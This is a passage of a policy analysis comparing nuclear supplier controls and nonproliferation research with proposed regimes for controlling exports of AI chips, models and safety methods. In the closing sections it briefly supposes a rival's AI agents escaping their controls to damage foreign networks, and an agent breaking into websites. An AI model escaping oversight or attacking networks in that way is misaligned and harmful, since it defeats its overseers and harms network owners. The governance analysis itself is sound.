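Buyers can object to published criteria, and they object most strongly to those they can't meet. President Bush's enrichment cut-off of 2004 failed partly for that reason, whereas almost any state could satisfy the 2011 conditions by changing its policies. The chip rules are closer to Bush's proposal, because a Chinese company can do little about where its parent is headquartered.

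Suppliers have sometimes accepted a weaker control to avoid being attacked as an exclusive club. In 1981 Britain wanted other governments to control components for enrichment centrifuges, and took its proposal to the Zangger Committee instead of the NSG. According to Stewart, British officials argued that developing countries would find it harder to attack the committee as a club of "nuclear haves and have-nots", because it had more members than the NSG and drew its authority from commitments under the NPT. But the committee's narrow mandate left it little room to control ordinary industrial goods.

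Unpublished criteria avoid some of these arguments but make people suspicious. Reports of secret meetings in London in the 1970s led to talk of a cartel, and the NSG published its guidelines partly in response. Senators now want to read the side letters to the Saudi agreement, and companies left out of OpenAI's limited release can't find out why. McGoldrick (2011), in *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, credits NSG members with "considerable restraint" but lists the group's doubtful legitimacy among its constraints. McGoldrick negotiated nuclear agreements for the United States, so at least one insider shares this concern.

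Suspicion seems the more serious of the two drawbacks when a supplier needs other governments' help. The General Assembly can criticise the NSG's published guidelines but can't change them. Malaysia, by contrast, can decide how carefully to check the tenants of its data centres, and the Netherlands can decide how much to tell Washington about repairs. Governments have less reason to help if they don't know the terms of an arrangement or if they expect the terms to change.

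### When a leading supplier wants an exception

In 1976 CoCom turned down an American request to let the Cyril Bath company sell presses to the Soviet Union. This is the only one of the seven cases in which fellow suppliers formally and finally blocked an exception that the United States wanted. Opponents of India's nuclear waiver obtained a public statement on testing and then dropped their opposition. Members of the MTCR did not accept the American proposal on drones, but the United States adopted it anyway.

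CoCom's members could veto individual sales, a power no later group has had. In the later groups, a leading supplier needs the others' consent only if it wants to change the group's written rules, or if the buyer also wants to trade with the other suppliers, as India did. The United States can supply enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, and China can supply reactors to Pakistan, without any other supplier taking part. CoCom's veto was a stronger restraint, but it ended soon after the Soviet Union collapsed.

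Licensing does little to prevent such exceptions, but other domestic laws can slow them. The Saudi agreement had to go before Congress for ninety days, whereas the State Department announced its new treatment of large drones without a comparable delay.

Hibbs (2017), a nuclear policy specialist, argues that the NSG avoided geostrategic confrontation for twenty years, until the 1990s, and that its members' rivalries have troubled it since. Confrontation was easier to avoid because the full group did not meet for most of those twenty years. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, Christopher Ford (2022) considered the regimes against weapons of mass destruction still viable, but not the post-Cold War structures for controlling advanced conventional arms. His distinction fits the Wassenaar Arrangement's troubles with Russia. The Saudi agreement, signed four years later,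 is harder to reconcile with his confidence in the nuclear rules, because the government that pressed for those rules is the one making the exception.

### Whether one method can replace the other

A licence can be enough by itself when one country controls the supply. One Dutch decision kept EUV machines out of China. The United States has had nearly as much control over the supply of AI chips. In both cases the control will last only until China can make the product itself, which it is trying to do.

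Restraint can work with little licensing when there are few exporters and governments can watch them closely. The French and West German declarations of 1976 and 1977 held because only a handful of companies could build a reprocessing plant, and none could hide one in a shipment. By the time of Khan's network, however, small workshops could make centrifuge parts, and promises between governments did not stop a factory in a country without an export-control law from producing them.

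Most goods fall between these extremes, and for them each method depends on the other. When Britain decided to control inverters in 1978, it also had to approach eleven other governments, because Pakistan could buy from their companies instead. Neither method has much effect on a supplier outside the understanding. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) found that the traditional tools might slow down the poorer states that had begun to export missiles, or make them pay more, but largely failed to affect them.

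Licensing and informal restraint can also conflict, because a licensing rule has to say what it covers, while an informal deal may depend on leaving that unsaid. The Dutch government dealt with this in 2023 by writing a rule about machines that named neither China nor ASML. Such wording works only if everyone has a reason to go along with it.

### Does nuclear assistance lead to weapons?

Suppliers accept these costs because they believe controls slow weapons programmes. Researchers have tested this belief mostly on nuclear weapons programmes, usually by studying what happens when controls are absent and a state gets help.

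Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, counts a state as having received sensitive nuclear assistance if a more advanced nuclear state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Reactors, scientific exchanges and missiles do not count. Twelve states met this definition, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

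His main model covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated how various factors changed the risk of a country acquiring a weapon in a given year. It allowed for wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and openness to trade. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which multiplies the risk by

e^2.093 ≈ 8.1,

an increase of 711 per cent. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent.

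The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Nine states acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The standard error in the main model implies a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 28 times the risk. Kroenig removed each of the three countries in turn and the finding held. But classifying the cases was difficult. He cites Egypt as a state that failed for lack of substantial foreign help, but also lists it as a recipient because of French assistance with reprocessing from 1980.

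Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that even training scientists or supplying reactors made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. If he is right, the NSG's basic bargain of reactors in return for inspections creates some of the proliferation risk it is meant to limit.

Other researchers dispute this. Kroenig and three other scholars responded in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). McGoldrick saw little evidence that deciding to build power reactors makes a weapons programme more likely. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that civilian programmes increase a state's technical ability, but argues that they also have political effects that discourage proliferation, because a state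 with reactors is more likely to be caught if it starts a secret weapons programme and has more to lose from sanctions.

The studies partly measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, which may lead to a large programme or to almost nothing, while Miller looks at states with nuclear energy programmes. A state could gain useful skills from an agreement without building the reactors that would make it vulnerable to sanctions. Even so, the two give suppliers opposite advice. Fuhrmann wants them to reconsider civilian assistance, whereas Miller's argument suggests that such assistance can give them influence.

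### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that buyers get dangerous technology when many suppliers compete, and that great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel. Such a cartel is easiest to organise when one power dominates and hardest when several are intense rivals.

To test the theory, Gheorghe compiled a chronology of nuclear trade up to 2014, using documents from twenty archives. It identifies the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She compared changes in this trade with the spread of nuclear weapons and added case studies of India, South Korea and Romania. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight years) and one between 1991 and 2014 (one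 in twenty-four years). South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period.

The trend fits her theory, but three periods are very few observations, and other things changed at the same time. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, credits the decline to American sanctions, which became a credible threat in the late 1970s. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later work, one reviewer points out that supplier controls were developing alongside the sanctions. Both explanations predict a decline after the mid-1970s, so the decline alone isn't enough to choose between them.

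Gheorghe calls the NSG a highly effective cartel from 1975, while Stewart, drawing on archives, considers it incomplete until the 1990s. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Gheorghe counts sales of whole plants and leaves out components, while Stewart is mainly concerned with components. Under the published guidelines and American pressure, suppliers could have stopped selling complete enrichment plants in the 1970s while still allowing exports of the parts.

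Gheorghe's prediction for a world of several great powers is also untested. Early (2020) notes in *Article Review 136* that there were no observations to test it against. In *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe warns that the conditions that once helped states get nuclear weapons are returning. Brennan (2025) argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that as the United States loses its dominance in nuclear exports, it also loses some of its ability to steer non-proliferation norms. Both arguments imply that supplier agreements will weaken, though neither shows how fast.

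### Building centrifuges without help

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that export controls can prevent proliferation. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and argued that even developing countries may now be able to build simple centrifuges without foreign help. If so, a determined state can still succeed even if suppliers refuse every order, and governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

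Kroenig's results give Kemp some support. Countries above a threshold of industrial capacity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring a weapon, a much larger difference than foreign assistance made. To pass the threshold, a country had to produce steel and be able to generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity, which many developing countries can now do. But a state that can do without help may still benefit from it. Kroenig reports that Iraq spent 1981 to 1991 trying centrifuges, lasers, chemical processes and other methods before settling on electromagnetic separation. A supplier with a working design could have saved it much of that time.

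Koch (2019), in *Frustration and Delay*, takes a position between the two. She argues that controls matter through their secondary effects, by frustrating and slowing programmes they don't stop. Delay can amount to prevention if it gives a government time to change its mind. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weapons programme needs eight years and has a 7 per cent chance each year of being abandoned because of cost, foreign pressure or a change of leader. The chance that it finishes is 0.93⁸, or about 56 per cent. If controls add six years, the chance falls to 0.93¹⁴, or about 36 per cent. Argentina's Condor II missile programme followed this course. It lost its funding and political support before the missile's guidance system worked.

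The value of a delay therefore depends on what else happens during it. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which dangerous AI capabilities become cheaper over time. Export controls and limits on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring these capabilities, but only for a limited period, because falling costs allow more actors to afford them. This is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI has no datable event equivalent to a first nuclear test.

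### Suppliers refuse the buyers they suspect

All of this research has to deal with the fact that suppliers don't refuse buyers at random. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are determined to get a bomb. Suppliers refuse 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A determined state has a 50 per cent chance of success with supplies and 25 per cent without. So 4 of the 24 refused states get the bomb (about 17 per cent), compared with 2 of the 76 supplied states (less than 3 per cent). Refusal halves every determined state's chance of getting a bomb, but a simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that it makes a state about six times as likely to get one.

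A buyer who expects a refusal may not apply for a licence, so licensing records also miss some of the sales that controls deter. Similarly, Miller argues that sanctions look ineffective because researchers see them only where they have failed to deter. States that feared sanctions never started a weapons programme, so there was nothing to punish.

Studies of assistance can be biased in the opposite direction, because suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that a supplier's strategic position most influenced whether it provided sensitive assistance. Suppliers favoured states with which they shared an enemy, as when France helped Israel and China helped Pakistan. Such states have strong reasons to want a bomb even without help, so some of the increase in risk that Kroenig attributes to assistance may come from the threats these states faced.

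Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching recipients with similar states that had received no help, and the estimated increase rose to more than 1,200 per cent. The result is therefore less likely to come only from differences in wealth, rivalries or alliances. But matching can account only for recorded characteristics, which do not include a government's determination to get a bomb.

The evidence on civilian trade also poses a problem for Gheorghe's argument. She assumes that suppliers compete mainly for market share, so a cartel that ends the competition removes their main reason to offer dangerous terms. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used civilian agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 for strategic purposes, such as strengthening ties with friendly democracies. He found very little support for an explanation based on norms and non-proliferation.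 A supplier with strategic motives may help a partner even when no rival is bidding. The American offer to Saudi Arabia could fit either account, since Washington wants both the reactor contracts and the alliance.

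## Designs proposed for transfers of advanced AI

Most designs for controlling the spread of advanced AI borrow from nuclear controls. They include an agency like the IAEA, a treaty like the NPT and a supplier group for chips. How well each would work depends on what the supplier transfers. A company can sell a foreign customer chips, rent it computing time in a data centre, give it a model's weights, or let it query a model while keeping the weights. It can also share know-how, including methods for testing and controlling models.

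### What a supplier still controls after a transfer

| | Can the supplier count it? | Attach conditions? | Withdraw it? | Detect resale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by number and performance | Yes, before delivery | No, though it can refuse the next order | Sometimes, from records and site visits |
| Remote computing | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes, and change them later | Yes, at once | Sometimes, if it knows whom the tenant works for |
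| Model weights | Only the copy it hands over | Yes, in a contract | No | Rarely |
| Access to a running model | Yes, by account and request | Yes, and change them later | Yes, at once | Sometimes, from patterns of use |
| Know-how | Hardly | Yes, but it can seldom check them | No | Almost never |
| Safety methods | Hardly | Seldom worth trying | No | Seldom matters |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) gives the usual reasons for basing controls on computing power. Large training runs use enough electricity to be detected, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and officials can count operations. But a supplier can't take chips back, and a chip can run for years without Nvidia's help, unlike a lithography machine, which needs its maker's engineers.

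Remote computing and model access are the easiest transfers to withdraw, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. For the same reason, foreign governments are reluctant to depend on them. A customer can also give others access by passing on their requests through its own account, or use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation.

Model weights are the hardest to control. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, and copying it costs almost nothing. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found nonphysical assets far harder to govern than physical ones. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a capable model can run on local hardware, nobody can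 enforce its guardrails or verify what the user does with it.

### A supplier group for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for a supplier group. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with agreed safeguards. Belfield takes the rule from Article III of the NPT.

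A supplier group for advanced AI could be small, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. Taiwan belongs to none of the existing supplier groups, so the new group would need a different form of membership. An informal arrangement would make that easier, because governments that don't recognise Taiwan as a state would not have to sign a treaty with it.

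Belfield proposes starting with a registry that records each advanced chip from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to set it up. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. After the registry was set up, inspectors would check chips at random. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last phase.

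Random checks work well against large diversions. Suppose that someone has removed 1,000 chips from a registered stock of 100,000. The chance that an inspector who checks 300 random chips finds all of them in place is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of discovering the theft. Small diversions are harder to find. If 758 H100s, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, are missing from a stock of a million, inspectors need to check nearly 4,000 chips to have the same chance.

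The political problems are harder to solve than the problem of counting chips. The United States already controls most of the supply, so joining a group would mainly limit its own freedom to make exceptions. In September 2024, Belfield expected strict chip controls to last because both American parties supported them, but Washington has since opened a route for H200 sales to China. A buyer has little reason to accept inspectors if it can get the chips through a bilateral deal with Washington. However, the United States now lacks regular help from the countries where the chips end up, which the group could provide. Those countries would be more willing to help if they had some say in the next rule change.

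Belfield also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon out of date. That is true for a company competing to train the best model, but obsolescence matters much less to a buyer that wants to run existing models, since older chips can still do that. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown substitutes, and that importers might resent it as another division between haves and have-nots.

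*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, using export controls, production quotas, a chip registry and limits built into the hardware. Because this system would restrain the suppliers' own companies as well as foreign buyers, it is closer to arms control than to export control. The United States would have to accept limits on its own companies' AI training, a far larger concession than losing some sales.

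### Access in return for safety and security standards

In Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would provide the safeguards. It would set standards for training advanced models, check that countries followed them, and help its members share the benefits. Companies might have to notify their government before a large training run, protect the weights from theft and submit the finished model to outside testers. A country that enforced these rules could import advanced chips without limit.

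The security standards are especially relevant to exports because if thieves copy the weights of a powerful model that a buyer trained on imported chips, the supplier has in effect helped the thieves obtain it too. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Suppliers would therefore have been asking foreign buyers for better protection than their own companies provided.

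An agency also needs a way to check compliance. The IAEA had no model agreement for full inspections until about thirteen years after it was founded, and Belfield expects an AI agency to grow just as gradually. Ansari rated twenty technical mechanisms that such an agency might use. Cloud companies' billing records are already available, but they don't show what a customer does with its own chips. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

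Software that detects undeclared training runs with 95 per cent accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are undeclared training runs and the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10, but also 49.5 of the other 990, so about five in every six alarms would be false. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm, and companies that had done nothing wrong would have to reveal some confidential information. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, say that designers of AI agreements will have to manage this trade-off between transparency and security.

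Meters on the chips themselves would be less intrusive. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip carries 10,000 small blocks of up to 40,000 transistors, which count down an authorised allowance of computation. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up at most

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the total. But there is no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have the feature. If work had begun when he wrote in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use some time between late 2031 and 2034. By then the suppliers may have lost the near-monopoly that would let them insist on such meters.

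This objection is strong against any plan that needs full inspection soon, but weaker against a modest plan, since an inspectorate doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Ansari argues that the right standard is hardware that reveals tampering, much as the IAEA relies on detecting violations. Membership is a more awkward problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely than a universal one, and such an agency would mainly inspect the countries that worry the suppliers least.

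American companies have started to accept some standards at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how the companies govern themselves and does not entitle foreign customers who meet the same standards to receive a model. An auditor could later make an offer of access in return for meeting standards more credible by checking how a company vets its customers.

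### A Wassenaar list for models

A less ambitious approach would add models to the lists that suppliers already share. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests new entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement or EU law for specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition. He also wants governments to publish how they interpret the existing entries, which cover "required" technology, as well as software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. A general machine-learning algorithm would usually fall outside both categories, but a model trained on carefully labelled images of military targets might be covered.

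This approach would need no inspectorate and would give exporters a clearer answer than they have now. But the Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor place to start in 2026, because Russia can block any new entry and China, the second-largest producer of advanced models, is not a member. A smaller group of willing governments could copy the procedure, with a common list and regular reports of refusals, as some have already done for quantum computers and chipmaking tools. That might be a reasonable first step, since officials would gain practice in recognising dangerous models before anyone asked them to veto a sale.

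They would soon have to decide what counts as misuse. A nuclear licensing officer knows which end uses to refuse, because the guidelines name nuclear explosives and uninspected fuel plants. SIPRI finds that years of discussion have produced no agreement on which military and security uses of AI call for strict export controls. Governments still disagree about how far a weapon may choose its own targets. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes has no equivalent in AI. The problem is worst in cybersecurity, where a defender looking for a flaw to repair and an attacker looking for one to exploit may send the model the same request.

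Governments can agree more easily on the most extreme cases. Existing rules let them stop the transfer of a model meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, and few governments want terrorists to have a capable hacking tool. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on whether the United States and China could coordinate against such misuse, written by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue. A control list limited to these cases would be short, but governments might apply it.

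Licensing officers would also have trouble detecting exports. A model leaves the country as a file transfer, so customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect. SIPRI expects enforcement to rely on specialised audits and digital forensics, and warns that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### A ministry applies to two developers

The NSG's rule on shared refusals could be adapted to model access. Suppose a foreign interior ministry asks developer A for a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, saying it will use the model to test its own networks. Developer A discovers that the ministry's contractor has broken into journalists' phones, and refuses. The ministry then applies to developer B in another country.

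Currently, B may not know that A refused. Unless A's government required a licence, the refusal is a private business decision that leaves no official record. Under a no-undercut rule, A would report the refusal to its government, which would notify the other members. The notice would name the ministry and the contractor and describe the capability they wanted. B would have to consult A's government, through B's own government, before giving access. B could still agree, perhaps on condition that the contractor had no account and that B could monitor every request.

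The notices would have to go through governments, because competition authorities might suspect a boycott if A and B told each other directly which customers to refuse. But a government that forwards a notice about a foreign ministry takes a diplomatic position, and it may prefer not to forward one about an ally's ministry. B's government may also want the ministry's goodwill more than A's government does.

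Matching the two applications is harder for AI models than for machine tools. Officials can compare two lathes by their accuracy, but two models may differ in hundreds of ways. Members would need a common test of hacking ability and a score above which the rule applied. They would also need to recognise the ministry if it applied through a university or a software company. Ansari notes that if one provider refuses a customer computing, the customer can split its work among several others. A customer who was refused a model could likewise split its work among small accounts, so the rule would suit only models that developers release to a short list of checked customers.

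The ministry can also wait for an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the lag is L and the refused model came out a months before the refusal, the refusal gains at most

L − a

months. With L = 4 and a = 1, that is three months. Wassenaar members may take up to 60 days to notify one another of a refusal, which would use up two of the three. A workable rule for models would have to deliver notices within days.

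Four months is an average lag for general ability, and the lag in hacking may be longer or shorter. The ministry would also need its own computers and people who could adapt the model. Even so, if these figures are roughly right, sharing refusals can only delay a determined government.

A short delay may still be useful. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to almost everyone. Defenders can use that time to repair software and prepare for attacks. On this view, a no-undercut rule is useful if it keeps the buffer from shrinking further and someone repairs the software in the meantime. Limited releases such as Anthropic's Glasswing programme already try to preserve the buffer and use it for repairs.

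### China's draft controls on models

Open-weight developers are a version of the third seller in the supplier game, and many of the best are Chinese. The Chinese government has begun to build a licensing system that could restrain them. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

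China's draft export controls would restrict the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft also covers core technology for models trained on data that China classes as important. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) instead describes important data and two trillion parameters as conditions that must both be met, which would cover fewer models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, so more models will exceed the parameter threshold.

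AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces, so foreign customers could still use Chinese models over the internet. Washington has done almost the opposite. The American letter of June 2026 treated access as an export, while the November chip rule removed the unused control on weights, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese approach fits the comparison above better, because a developer can withdraw access but can't recall weights.

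The draft would place few limits on open models, however. It exempts technology already in the public domain and would give exporters of open-source AI streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. Beijing has good reason to allow these exports, since Chinese companies won foreign users by publishing their models' weights.

One part of the system took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue had such a requirement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release their models openly and license them abroad. The account added that AI companies could continue commercialising "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax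 clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

For now, the system records exports more than it restrains them. But a government can't promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't license, and China will soon have licences and records. Its commerce ministry justifies the controls partly by the danger that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, a worry the US government shares. If the two governments ever agreed to hold back the weights of a particular kind of model, China would have the legal authority to do it, but the United States would need a new rule because it has just deleted its own control.

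### Is non-proliferation the wrong framework?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the whole nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology used mostly for business, while the most important use of splitting the atom is in weapons. AI also has no input that suppliers can withhold as they do plutonium and enriched uranium, they say. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, they argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

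Some would rather build on bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

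Some critics of the IAEA comparison had objected that AI is intangible. Belfield replied in 2024 that training is tangible, even though the finished model may not be. If training runs kept growing on trend, he wrote, the largest one in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. He compared training a model to enriching uranium because each depends on a scarce input that governments can regulate.

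The comparison with nuclear technology fails in an important way because a developer can train a model once and then copy it without limit, whereas an enrichment plant has to do more work for every additional bomb. Chip controls can affect who trains a model, but they don't stop it from being copied afterwards. Anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs many chips, however.

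The argument about gradual value has less force against export controls than it seems. If a better model gives its owner a somewhat greater advantage, keeping a rival some months behind is also worth something. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls buy time, and object mainly to the idea that they can lock a technology away. They were also writing in June 2025, when it was fair to say that nobody knew whether models helped attackers much. That is harder to say about hacking since April 2026, when Anthropic reported the software flaws it had found using Mythos Preview.

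The strongest objection to the nuclear model may be that far more buyers want advanced AI than wanted nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. Suppliers had to refuse only a few determined governments. Almost every government and large company wants advanced AI, so a supplier group would have to refuse far more customers or restrict only a few capabilities that most of them can do without.

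The nuclear model still has supporters. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile account in the Washington Free Beacon, reports that Sebastian Mallaby called in *Foreign Affairs* for an AI equivalent of the NPT. Vermeer offers a more useful test than either side's general verdict. He thinks a structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. These conditions fit the largest training runs but not models that anyone can download.

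### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Suppliers may want to transfer technology even to an adversary. If a rival's AI agents are likely to escape their controls and damage foreign networks, helping the rival control them also protects the supplier. The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld the locks.

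In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology helps to explain when states share it with rivals. A government can explain a simple method in a conversation or a document. A complex method depends on knowledge that engineers acquire through practice, so engineers from the two states have to work closely together, which risks exposing details of both sides' weapons.

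The same distinction probably applies to AI. A government can describe how it tests a model before release without revealing how to build one. Helping a rival to secure its data centres or retrain an unsafe model would require prolonged contact between engineers, who might learn much more about each other's systems. Some simple transfers are also risky, such as sharing a set of problems for testing hacking ability, which could be used to train a model to hack better.

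The United States and China have begun with simple measures. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and said it respected the American choice of words.

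Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, when he said he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This would transfer safety methods between rivals. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year. As the two governments describe it, the dialogue does not cover which models or chips either may supply to others.

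The incident channel could still support restraint, because suppliers can't hold each other to an understanding if they don't know what has happened. Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
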